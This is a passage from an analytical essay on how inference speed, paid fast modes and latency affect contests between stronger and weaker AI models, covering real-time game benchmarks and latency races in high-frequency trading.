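(communication delay)^(2/3) × (memory time on one chip)^(1/3)

Doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the time by 21 per cent, while halving the communication delay between chips cuts it by 37 per cent. Erdil concludes that this delay limits large services more than memory bandwidth does.

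Erdil's estimates for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, show how expensive the last gains in speed are. At an economical setting, 54 H100s handle 247 requests together, and each user gets 116 tokens per second at a cost of $1.10 per million tokens. The highest possible speed is 215 tokens per second, with 14 chips working on a single request. At Erdil's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that comes to about $36 per million tokens, which is 33 times the cost for less than twice the speed.

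Some speed gains cost much less. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. This doesn't change the quality of the text. If the large model accepts each guess 80 per cent of the time, four guesses yield about three tokens per pass. In one of Erdil's estimates, speculative decoding doubled the speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and raised the cost per token by 12 per cent.

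A smaller model is also faster on the same hardware. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a tenth of the size runs about three times as fast. If the weaker model in the worked example were that much smaller than its rival, its time would fall from 19 minutes to about six. The rule may overstate how fast small models are. Dong and colleagues found that a model with a quarter of the parameters ran 1.3 times as fast, rather than twice as fast as the rule predicts.

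### Fast modes

Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the standard output speed. The company runs the same model in a faster configuration and states that its capabilities do not change. Fast mode mainly speeds up output, not the time to first token, so it does little for a task with a long input and a short answer. If a model takes 17 seconds to read a file and 10 seconds to write its reply, fast mode shortens the total from 27 seconds to 21 at best.

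The price of this speed fell quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic offered its new *Fast mode* for Claude Opus 4.6 to customers on a waiting list. *Fast Mode* (2026), a blogger's notes on the company's documentation, lists the price as $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard rate. By November, Anthropic charged $8 and $40 for Opus 5.5, about twice the standard rate, and $16 and $80 for the more capable Fable 5.2. OpenAI also advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for its *Fast mode*, and charges twice the standard rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

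Customers can't count on getting the higher speed when they need it. When users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reach their limit for fast mode, the program returns to standard speed. OpenAI may also return customers to standard speed if their traffic rises too fast. It advises anyone who sends more than a million input tokens per minute to increase traffic by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. A company under sudden attack might want to increase its traffic tenfold at once, but at that rate the increase would take well over an hour.

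OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises a typical speed above 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only to customers with enterprise contracts. OpenAI does not guarantee a speed for GPT-6 Astra in this mode.

Claude Code users who turn on fast mode in the middle of a job pay the full fast-mode price for the whole conversation so far, because Anthropic stores processed text separately for the two speeds. The model has to reread the conversation, which probably also delays its next reply. Someone who expects a contest to become urgent may do better to start in fast mode.

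### Fourteen times the speed

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (13 August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Before then, customers who wanted such speeds usually had to accept a smaller or more specialised model. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model OpenAI released in February, produced more than 1,000 tokens per second, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*.

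Both services use hardware from Cerebras, which makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer and puts 44 gigabytes of fast memory on it. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that the model's parameters stay on the chips, so they don't have to be fetched from separate memory for every token. Cerebras divides the model's layers among several wafers, and each token passes through them in turn. Er attributes the slowness of ordinary graphics chips to memory bandwidth, whereas Erdil puts more weight on the delay between chips. Using a few very large chips instead of many small ones should help with both.

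Faster tokens shorten a whole job by less than the advertised factor. Cerebras compared the two speeds on GDPval, a test made up of professional tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol working inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The fast service finished 5.6 times as quickly, with no loss of quality. If it really produced tokens 14 times as fast, the share of the original time that did not speed up, s, follows from

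s + (1 − s) ÷ 14 = 1 ÷ 5.6

This implies that about 12 per cent of the original time went to things other than writing tokens, such as waiting for tools. In a job that originally took an hour, that would be 7 minutes, with the other 53 spent writing tokens. The fast service cuts the 53 minutes to just under 4, for a total of nearly 11. Doubling the output speed again would save less than two more minutes, and even instant output would not shorten the 7 minutes spent on other things.

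Cerebras also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. It finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Claude Fable 5 took seven times as long, 78 hours and 27 minutes, to reach a similar accuracy, although Er puts the difference in output speed at a factor of eleven. The two models probably wrote different numbers of tokens, so this is weaker evidence about hardware than the GDPval comparison. Cerebras sells the service and ran both tests itself.

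Within two months, OpenAI offered similar gains on more common hardware. GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at up to eight times the standard speed, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, a post on Nvidia's blog. Artificial Analysis reports 45 to 49 tokens per second for the model, so eight times that would be about 360 to 390. An Ultrafast version of GPT-6.1 Sol followed on 9 October. It also runs at up to eight times the standard speed and costs six times the standard price, or $12 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026), a Chinese news report.

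An eightfold gain is much larger than Erdil's estimates for DeepSeek-V3 suggest, since they put the maximum speed at twice the economical speed. Those estimates assume an older chip and the communication delays typical of Nvidia's standard software. Newer chips and custom software may explain much of the difference.

### What speed does for the weaker side

In the worked example, the weaker model needs 56,000 tokens, 14 times as many as the stronger model's 4,000. Faster output alone makes up for the difference, since the weaker model finishes in 75 seconds at 750 tokens per second, while the stronger one takes 80 seconds at the standard 50 tokens per second.

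That result assumes that the model spends all its time generating tokens. Suppose instead that tools take up 12 per cent of each side's time at standard speed, as the GDPval figures suggest. The weaker model then waits about 150 seconds for tools, and the stronger one about 10. Even with the faster service, the weaker model needs about 220 seconds and loses to its rival, which takes 90. The side using the weaker model would gain more from faster tools, or from a model that makes fewer tool calls, than from even faster token generation.

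Speed and parallel work can be combined, because faster output shortens the serial part that extra instances can't. With unlimited instances, the two sides finish together when

serial share = speed advantage ÷ token multiplier

With a multiplier of 14 and equal speeds, the weaker side could keep up only if its serial share were no more than 7 per cent. The limit rises to 18 per cent if its output is 2.5 times as fast as its rival's, and to 57 per cent if it is eight times as fast. If sub-agents cut the time to 22 per cent of the original, as in Moonshot's best result, the 19 minutes would fall to 99 seconds with a fast mode and 31 seconds at eight times the speed. But parallel attempts fill up a batch, and high speed requires a small one, so a party that wants both needs more chips than it would for either alone.

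The extra cost is small for a single decision. At the Ultrafast price for GPT-6.1 Sol, 56,000 output tokens cost $3.36. The stronger side's 4,000 tokens would cost 4 cents at the standard rate of $10 per million, so the weaker side pays 84 times as much. A bank with one urgent question a day will not notice the difference, but a bank that screens 100,000 payments a day would pay $336,000 daily instead of $4,000.

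Customers seem to value speed highly. Erdil could reproduce the prices and speeds of 2024 commercial services by assuming that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so that a token arriving twice as fast is worth eight times as much. Eight times the speed for six times the price would then be a bargain, and the main obstacle would be getting access.

### Who can buy speed

According to OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, capacity is limited during the Ultrafast preview, and the company chooses customers based on availability and how well their work suits the service. One early user was Jane Street, a large trading firm. During such a preview, a firm with access has a large advantage over a competitor that uses the same model at standard speed.

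Access widened in the autumn. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that all users of GPT-6 Astra can use its Ultrafast mode. However, OpenAI does not guarantee that data stays in the European Union in that mode, so a European ministry or hospital that needs this guarantee has to use a slower mode or another model. Customers who use Claude through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry can't use Anthropic's fast mode.

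A developer with its own model has to find suitable hardware. A model with a trillion parameters of one byte each would need 23 Cerebras wafers just to store its parameters. Techzine reports that OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras covers up to 750 megawatts of computing power, and other buyers can't use what OpenAI has reserved. Ordinary graphics chips are easier to obtain, but an eightfold gain on them also requires people or models that can write the software.

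Users can avoid the sellers' limits by running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Erdil estimates that someone who rents 14 H100s for $28 an hour could run DeepSeek-V3 at 215 tokens per second for a single user. At that speed, the 56,000 tokens in the example take 260 seconds instead of 19 minutes, and no seller can slow the service down when demand is high. The estimate is for ideal conditions and an older model. Larger and more recent open models will tend to be slower on the same chips.

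Chinese laboratories can sell speed as well as buy it. Moonshot's faster service for Kimi K3.1 Pro cuts the time per task by a factor of 2.4, about what the American fast modes offer. US export controls restrict these laboratories' access to the newest chips, but older chips reduce the top speed less than one might expect. Erdil compared three generations of Nvidia hardware running Llama 3 70B:

| Chip | Maximum tokens per second | Chips needed |
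|---|---|---|
| H100 | 152 | 24 |
| A100 | 132 | 32 |
| V100 | 105 | 102 |

The V100, two generations older than the H100, can reach 69 per cent of its speed, but only with four times as many chips. A laboratory with old hardware can therefore run a few urgent jobs almost as fast as its rivals, and will run short of chips mainly when it has many to run. The comparison does not include the newer Blackwell generation, on which OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, so the gap to the best current service may be considerably larger.

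### When the opponent buys the same speed

So far only the weaker side has paid for speed. If both sides buy the same service, the ratio between their times stays at 14, and only the gap in seconds shrinks. The table gives the writing time for each side in the worked example.

| Output speed | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens per second | 1,120 s | 80 s | 1,040 s |
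| 125 (2.5 times) | 448 s | 32 s | 416 s |
| 400 (8 times) | 140 s | 10 s | 130 s |
| 750 (15 times) | 75 s | 5 s | 69 s |

Faster output does not help the weaker side in a race, because finishing 69 seconds late loses the prize, as finishing 17 minutes late would. It helps a great deal when a deadline is ten minutes away, because the weaker model can now finish in time. It also helps when the situation is changing. If an answer loses half its value every 20 minutes, the weaker model's answer keeps 96 per cent of its value at 750 tokens per second, up from 52 per cent at standard speed. The stronger model's answer keeps nearly all of its value, which is now only a slight advantage.

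As the gap shrinks, other sources of delay matter more. A 69-second gap is shorter than many people need to read and approve a proposal, so a stronger side with a slow approval process could lose even a race. At standard speed, it would lose only if its approval took more than 17 minutes longer than its rival's.

The owner of the stronger model may also be able to increase its lead. OpenAI used internal models to improve the software behind GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, according to a company executive whom Harris quotes. A developer with better models can use them to make its hardware faster and doesn't have to share the result. It can also reduce the number of tokens its models need. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If the stronger model in the example needed only 3,000 tokens instead of 4,000, the multiplier would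 rise from 14 to almost 19, and the weaker side would have to buy a third more speed to compensate.

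## Experiments in which the world changes while the model thinks

A slow model acts less often and on older information, as well as answering late. The worked example accounts only for the lateness, so measuring the other effects takes an experiment. Most tests of AI agents can't measure them because the game or website stops while the model is thinking. Since 2025, several research groups have built games that keep running, and some of them test agents on each game with and without pauses. *AutoPILOT* (2026), which introduces a set of games named AFK-Bench, measures what an agent loses to its own latency by the drop in results from the paused game to the running one. The loss depends on what happens to an idle player. In AFK-Bench's hostile games, an idle player loses health, a life or the whole attempt, while in the other games slow thinking only wastes time and budget.

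### Board games without a clock

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives an early measurement of the trade-off between a better model and more thinking. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Each program combined a network, which suggests moves, with a search that looks ahead from the current position. Jones varied the size of the network and the length of training, and had saved versions of the programs play 1,024 games per pair. Over most of the range between random and perfect play, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time.

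Jones then varied the amount of search from 1 position per move to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more search at the same playing strength. Ruiloba Portilla's data give a factor of 14 for language models with a similar gap in training, though this agreement may be a coincidence. The gains from more search levelled off, as they do with language models.

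The weaker program loses nothing by searching 15 times as many positions, because its opponent can't move until it has finished. In the later experiments, the situation can change while the model is still thinking.

### Quicker models and better models

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, had language models play the fighting game Street Fighter and trade shares in a simulated market, HFTBench. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and sped them up by storing their numbers with fewer bits. Cutting from 16 bits to 8 can double a model's speed with almost no loss of quality. Cutting to 4 can double it again but often reduces quality severely, so their method uses 4 bits only in the layers where it does the least harm. The table lists the six best configurations in each test, from quickest to slowest. The Street Fighter result is an Elo rating,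 which depends on wins and losses against the other models.

| Test | Parameters | Average bits | Latency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 8 | 142 ms | −1.25 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 6.8 | 195 ms | 5.99 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 8 | 222 ms | 2.19 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 16 | 349 ms | 0.25 |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 7.2 | 354 ms | 2.33 |
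| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −0.44 |
| HFTBench | 7 billion | 7.6 | 386 ms | −7.25% |
| HFTBench | 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.94% |
| HFTBench | 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| HFTBench | 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | 26.52% |
| HFTBench | 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | 23.14% |
| HFTBench | 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | 17.20% |

In both tests the best result lies between the extremes. The top Street Fighter player, a 3-billion-parameter model that took 195 milliseconds to respond, rated above larger models that took 354 milliseconds or more and a smaller one that took 142. A character needs about 200 milliseconds to complete an action, so a model gains nothing by answering sooner.

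Kang and colleagues also had compressed versions of the 3-billion-parameter model fight the 16-bit version. The compressed versions won 72.5 per cent of matches at a latency of 222 milliseconds, 80 per cent at 200 and only 12.5 per cent at 178, where compression had ruined the model's play. Each pairing had 40 matches, so the first two results differ by only three wins and the latency at which the win rate peaks is uncertain, but the drop at 178 milliseconds is far too large to be chance.

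HFTBench replays second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares. When the gap between the buying and selling price passes a threshold, each model decides whether to trade, and the simulator gives quicker models better prices. The 14-billion-parameter model earned 26.5 per cent at 713 milliseconds, while every 7-billion-parameter model in the table answered sooner and lost money. Speed helps only a model that makes good trades, and it can make other models lose money faster. Reducing the 14-billion-parameter model's precision from 16 bits to 8 cut its latency by 501 milliseconds and raised its return by six percentage points.

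The trading figures are weak evidence about real markets because they cover two shares on one day, 5 August 2024, and use a linear penalty for slowness that the researchers chose. More importantly for inference scaling, Kang and colleagues varied model size and numerical precision but not the length of reasoning. Their results show that a worse model can win by being quicker, but not whether it can win by thinking for longer.

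The same reversal appears with current models and a much larger gap in speed. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 180 tasks from six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The models read a text description of the game and choose from the legal actions. While a model decides, its last command stays in force, so Mario may keep running towards an enemy.

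GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response at medium reasoning effort. Jev, a decision model that scores a list of options instead of writing text, took about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when they were paused, but when they were running it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Two language models whose makers advertise their speed scored between GPT-6.1 Sol and Jev. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed scored 5.95 at 1.6 seconds per response, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 2.44 at 7.7 seconds.

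Jev's advantage did not come from speed alone. Pan and colleagues tested ten decision models that all responded in under a second on average, and their scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. The fastest model averaged 0.25 seconds and scored 7.42, while the highest scorer, StartLux 27B, was the second slowest at 0.82 seconds.

### A clock that counts tokens

The result of a test timed in seconds depends on both how many tokens a model uses and how fast its provider produces them. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the effect of provider speed by measuring time in tokens. In its Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the game advances one step each time the agent generates a fixed number of tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

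The Gym has three games. In Freeway the agent crosses several lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it prepares soup with a partner who follows a script of their own. Wen and colleagues compared three agents:

- The reactive agent uses DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chooses an action at every step.
- The planning agent uses DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which thinks for as many steps as it needs and then carries out a series of moves.
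- AgileThinker runs both models at once. The reactive model decides near the end of each step and can read the planner's unfinished reasoning.

The table shows average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokens per step | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
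| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent's score drops suddenly as events speed up. At 16,000 tokens per step it scores twice as much as the reactive agent, but at 8,000 it scores less than a third as much. A moderate increase in the pace of events can therefore reverse the ranking of two agents. The planner fails because the position changes while it is planning. In one game of Snake, it correctly worked out that the nearest apple was a trap, but the snake had moved by the time it finished, and the plan led into a wall.

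The reactive agent, by contrast, struggles with harder games. With the pace fixed at 8,000 tokens per step, its average score fell from 0.89 on easy versions of the games to 0.15 on hard ones. AgileThinker's planner gave it no advantage on the easy versions, where it scored 0.88, but it scored 0.50 on the hard ones.

AgileThinker runs two models, so its lead might come from using more computation. Wen and colleagues checked this by making the two models take turns within the same total number of tokens. The scores changed little, from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway, 0.54 to 0.58 in Snake and 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked. Most of the benefit therefore comes from dividing the work between a planner and a reactor. R1 averaged only 0.01 when its reasoning was cut short so that it could act at every step, because it usually ran out of tokens before choosing a move.

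These games are slow compared with Street Fighter. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so a step of 4,000 tokens lasts around three minutes and a step of 32,000 lasts about 25 minutes. These times are close to the timescale of the worked example, in which the weaker model needs 56,000 tokens. When Wen and colleagues ran the games in real time, with six minutes per step, the three agents ranked in the same order as with steps of 8,000 tokens.

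AgileThinker does not always beat the reactive agent. With the newer DeepSeek V3.2, on hard versions of the games at 4,000 tokens per step, it did slightly worse in Freeway and Overcooked and barely better in Snake. At that pace the planner has too little time to produce anything useful. The main results come from a single developer's models, because AgileThinker needs access to the planner's reasoning, which most companies hide.

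*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a token clock to compare models from different developers. Its 50 tasks include video games and copies of websites, where an agent might have to win a live auction or book a cinema seat before someone else takes it. Tang and colleagues ran six models on three clocks: one that pauses, one that follows real time, and the token clock, which advances a second for every 64 tokens.

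Higher reasoning effort helped all six models when the clock was paused. With each of the other two clocks, it helped some models and harmed others. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from low to high increased the share of tasks it completed from 42 to 58 per cent with the clock paused, but reduced it from 16 to 8 per cent in real time.

The token clock also provides the closest published evidence on whether a model can catch up with another by reasoning for longer. At low effort with the clock paused, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were almost equal, at 62 and 60 per cent. When generating tokens used up time, Claude scored 44 per cent and Kimi 24. High effort then raised Kimi to 36 per cent and lowered Claude to 30. Switching to high effort therefore cut Kimi's deficit from 20 points to 8 if Claude stayed at low effort, and put Kimi 6 points ahead if Claude switched too. Each task is worth two points,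 so that lead is only three tasks. The models worked on the tasks separately and could not interfere with each other.

GPT-6 Astra at high effort was the most reliable model in real time, completing 36 per cent of the tasks in all three attempts. Jev answered in less than a second but completed only 8 per cent in all three. Yet Jev had easily beaten one of OpenAI's models in the games that Pan and colleagues used. The pace of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. In one of their Snake games, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, whereas an agent booking a ticket can often take several seconds to read the page.

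People did much better than the models at the games but much worse on the websites. They completed 72 per cent of the games, while the best model completed 32 per cent. They also acted faster, every 0.87 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 to 11.1 seconds for the models. On the websites, people completed 7 per cent of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 52 per cent, perhaps because people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules.

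### Strong, slow players against weak, quick ones

In most of these tests, the model does not play against another model. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shooting game in which four models fight in the same arena. The game advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds whether or not a model has answered, and a character with no new command stands still. Wang and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for all models. The table shows scores, based on opponents defeated and survival time, for a match in which each model fights alone.

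| Model | Typical latency | Game pauses | 250 ms per step | 40 ms per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.24 s | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.86 s | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 s | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Gemini took 33 times as long to react as Qwen and 50 times as long as Gemma, but still outscored both by a wide margin. Its lead over Qwen shrank from 0.73 to 0.42 at the fastest pace. Wang and colleagues attribute the small models' slight gains to their opponents' decline rather than to better play.

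In a second tournament, with a different set of players, the small models gained little from their speed. At 40 milliseconds per step, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B each scored 0.14, barely more than the 0.12 scored by a player that chose its actions at random. The larger Qwen and Gemma models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, each scored 0.25. A simple rule-based program with almost no latency beat them all, scoring 0.31. Speed therefore helps only a player that has some minimum of skill, and in this game a few well-chosen rules can provide that skill.

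Slower models also tend to be better, so comparing models can't isolate the effect of delay. Wang and colleagues therefore made one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, wait before each action, which raised its latency without changing its ability. In the competitive matches, it fought the rule-based program.

| Added delay | Typical total latency | Score in competitive matches | Average over all four kinds of level |
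|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 s | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 s | 0.46 s | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 1 s | 1.21 s | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 3 s | 3.21 s | 0.16 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the model has the same ability as in the first but takes 15 times as long, much like the weaker side in the worked example, which matches its rival's quality at 14 times the delay. Its score in competitive matches falls by more than half, and it acts effectively in only 8 per cent of the game's steps, down from 74. In the second row, latency more than doubles but the score falls by only about a tenth. A party that cut its latency handicap from a factor of 15 to a factor of two would therefore recover most of what it had lost, at least at this pace.

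Extra inference compute helped one model but not another when the game kept running while they thought. Wang and colleagues used a level where four copies of a model collect coins as a team, and added a memory and several rounds of reasoning before each action. This roughly doubled Qwen 3.5 9B's latency, to 0.19 seconds, which was still short enough to keep up with the game at 250 milliseconds per step. Its score at that speed rose from 0 to 0.05 but remained very low. Gemini 3.1 Pro's latency rose from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. Its score improved very little at 250 milliseconds per step and fell at 40.

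### Teaching a model when to stop thinking

Many failures in these tests come from bad timing. Tang and colleagues had a judge model sort 2,326 failed attempts by their main cause. In 19 per cent the model thought for too long, in 13 per cent it acted when it should have waited or vice versa, and in 9 per cent it missed a change on the screen. A model can make such mistakes even after noting the deadline. In a game of Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, then repeatedly checked the coordinates until 12.5 seconds had passed.

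In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to handle time better, using two simple games, Snake and Frogger (in which a frog crosses a busy road). The game clock advances one step every 400, 200, 100 or 50 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, each step lasts between one and eight seconds.

The usual method trains the model on games that pause while it thinks. Schneider and colleagues made three changes. They trained the model on games that keep running, showed it each new position while it was still reasoning so that it could revise its decision, and gradually sped the game up during training, starting from 1,600 tokens per step. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time in Snake, where the maximum score is 1. The new task is a version of the game not used in training.

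| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens per step | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused games | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Running games | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| + new positions during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| + gradual speeding up | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Training on running games made the largest difference at both speeds. Showing the model new positions while it reasoned helped mainly at the slower speed, where it had time to use them. At the highest speed, gradually speeding up the game made a large difference on familiar tasks but little on the new task.

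How the models lost shows what they had learned. On the new Frogger task, at 50 tokens per step, the model that had trained on paused games lost every game because a car hit it while it was still thinking. Another version, which had to answer within 50 tokens, lost 76 per cent of its games through wrong moves. The model with the full training won 69 per cent of its games, lost 19 per cent by acting too late and lost 12 per cent through wrong moves.

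Reasoning remained useful even at the highest speed. Schneider and colleagues also trained a version that acted immediately, without reasoning, and the two versions that had learned to reason under time pressure matched or beat it at every speed. Fifty tokens is only a sentence or two, so brief reasoning can be worth the delay even when the world changes every second.

AgileThinker did poorly in this study, averaging 18 per cent on the new tasks. This doesn't contradict the results of Wen and colleagues, because Schneider and colleagues built AgileThinker from their own small model, and their slowest clock was ten times faster than the fastest in the Gym. A reactor that must decide within 50 or even 400 tokens has little time to use a planner's output.

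The training has only been tried on one 4-billion-parameter model in two games on small grids, and the new tasks were variants of the games the model had practised. Starting slowly also requires control over the speed of the world, which is possible in a simulator but not against a real opponent.

A slow, strong model can also write instructions that improve a quick model's play without changing the quick model's parameters. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study recordings of Jev's failures, try other moves in paused games and write instructions for Jev to follow. Jev then played alone. Two rounds raised its average score from 13.51 to 24.19, with improvements in all six kinds of game. The gains depended on testing the instructions in games. In a one-round comparison, instructions that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote from the recordings alone gave a score of 13.08, no better than having none, while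 instructions tested both by GPT-6.1 Sol in paused games and by Jev in running ones gave 19.35.

This method does some of the thinking in advance, so a party with plenty of computing power but a mediocre quick model could use it between contests. However, the games have no human or AI opponent who might look for gaps in Jev's instructions. The stronger side can also use the method with a better teacher model.

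### An experiment still to be done

No study here has a stronger model compete against a weaker one that has more inference compute, with both on the same clock. Tang and colleagues varied reasoning effort on one clock, but each model worked alone. Wang and colleagues had models fight each other, but with extended reasoning switched off. Combining the two designs would provide this test.

The experimenters would first let the models play with the clock paused and increase the weaker one's reasoning until it won half its matches. The ratio of its token use to the stronger model's would be the token multiplier for that game. If no amount of reasoning got it to half, it would be limited by ability, and there would be no point in starting the clock.

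The experimenters would then keep both budgets fixed and run the game at different speeds. Suppose the stronger model needs 400 tokens per move and the weaker one 5,600. With 6,000 tokens per step, both can move at every step and should still win about equally often. With 1,000 tokens per step, the stronger model moves at every step and the weaker one at every sixth. The important findings would be the speed at which the weaker model starts to lose and whether its results then decline gradually, as in the shooting game, or collapse, like those of the planning agent in the Gym.

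A further set of matches would delay the stronger model's moves until they took as long as the weaker model's. If the two sides then won equally often again, latency alone would explain the earlier losses. If they didn't, the weaker model would also be worse at acting on old information, and faster output might not be enough to close the gap. In another set, each side could choose its own reasoning effort, and the weaker one could use parallel attempts or a faster service, as in a real contest.

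The test would need many more matches than the 40 per pair in Street Fighter. With 40 matches between equal players, chance can move the result by about 15 percentage points in either direction. Distinguishing a 40 per cent chance of winning from an even one takes around 200 matches at each speed.

In most of the published games, the situation changes while the model thinks. A puzzle with a prize for the first correct solution would instead test a race, and the same puzzle with a fixed closing time would test a deadline contest.

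## High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. Much of this trading is a race, because an exchange gives an entire offer to the first order that accepts it. The two models in the worked example take 80 seconds and 19 minutes, which is far too slow to compete. Language models have a better chance in slower kinds of trading, such as buying shares after reading the news, but the evidence there on whether more reasoning helps is mostly discouraging.

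### How the first message takes the profit

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the unaccepted offers to buy and sell it. A trader adds to the book by sending a limit order, which states a quantity and the worst price the trader will take. When an order to buy meets an offer to sell at the same price or lower, the exchange's computer makes the trade. If several offers could fill the order, the computer uses the one with the best price, or the oldest if prices are equal. It handles messages about a share one at a time, in the order they arrive, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) explain in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*.

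Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when public news raises its value to £10.02. The offer is now a stale quote, because its price doesn't reflect the news. The firm sends a message to cancel it, while other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If one of those orders arrives before the cancellation, its sender gains 2 pence per share at the first firm's expense, and every later message fails. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. The winner doesn't need better information or judgement than the others. Even if all the firms see the news at the same moment and have identical equipment, one message must still come first.

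Budish, Cramton and Shim studied opportunities to profit from brief price differences between a futures contract and an exchange-traded fund that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices move almost exactly together over a minute or an hour, but not from one millisecond to the next. If the futures price rises first, a firm can sell the futures and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up. Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* that these opportunities lasted for a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but remained just as profitable. The opportunities in this one pair of investments were worth about $75 million a year.

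Competition had therefore made the winners faster without reducing the prize. In 2010 a new $300 million cable cut the time data took to travel between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and firms reportedly paid up to $300,000 a month to use it. Within a few years, some had moved to microwave towers and laser beams. When all competitors buy the same increase in speed, their order stays the same but their costs rise.

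### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they show who won a race but not who else took part. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages about FTSE 350 shares sent between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers for the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and the second message came too soon to be a reaction to the first.

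Each share in the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies, averaged 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), though the median lead was 46 microseconds and the mean was 79. In about 4 per cent of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. Races took up an average of 0.043 seconds a day per share but accounted for about 22 per cent of the trading volume.

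The average race was worth only about £2, but there were some 71,000 a day, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom. They extrapolate this to about $5 billion for share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. Investors bear part of this cost, because firms that post offers charge more to cover the risk of sniping. Ending the races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity by an estimated 17 per cent. However, the races cost only about 0.005 per cent of the total value traded.

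Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and accounted for 87 per cent of the losses. Investing in speed therefore gives a firm a chance in most races but does not guarantee a win in any particular one.

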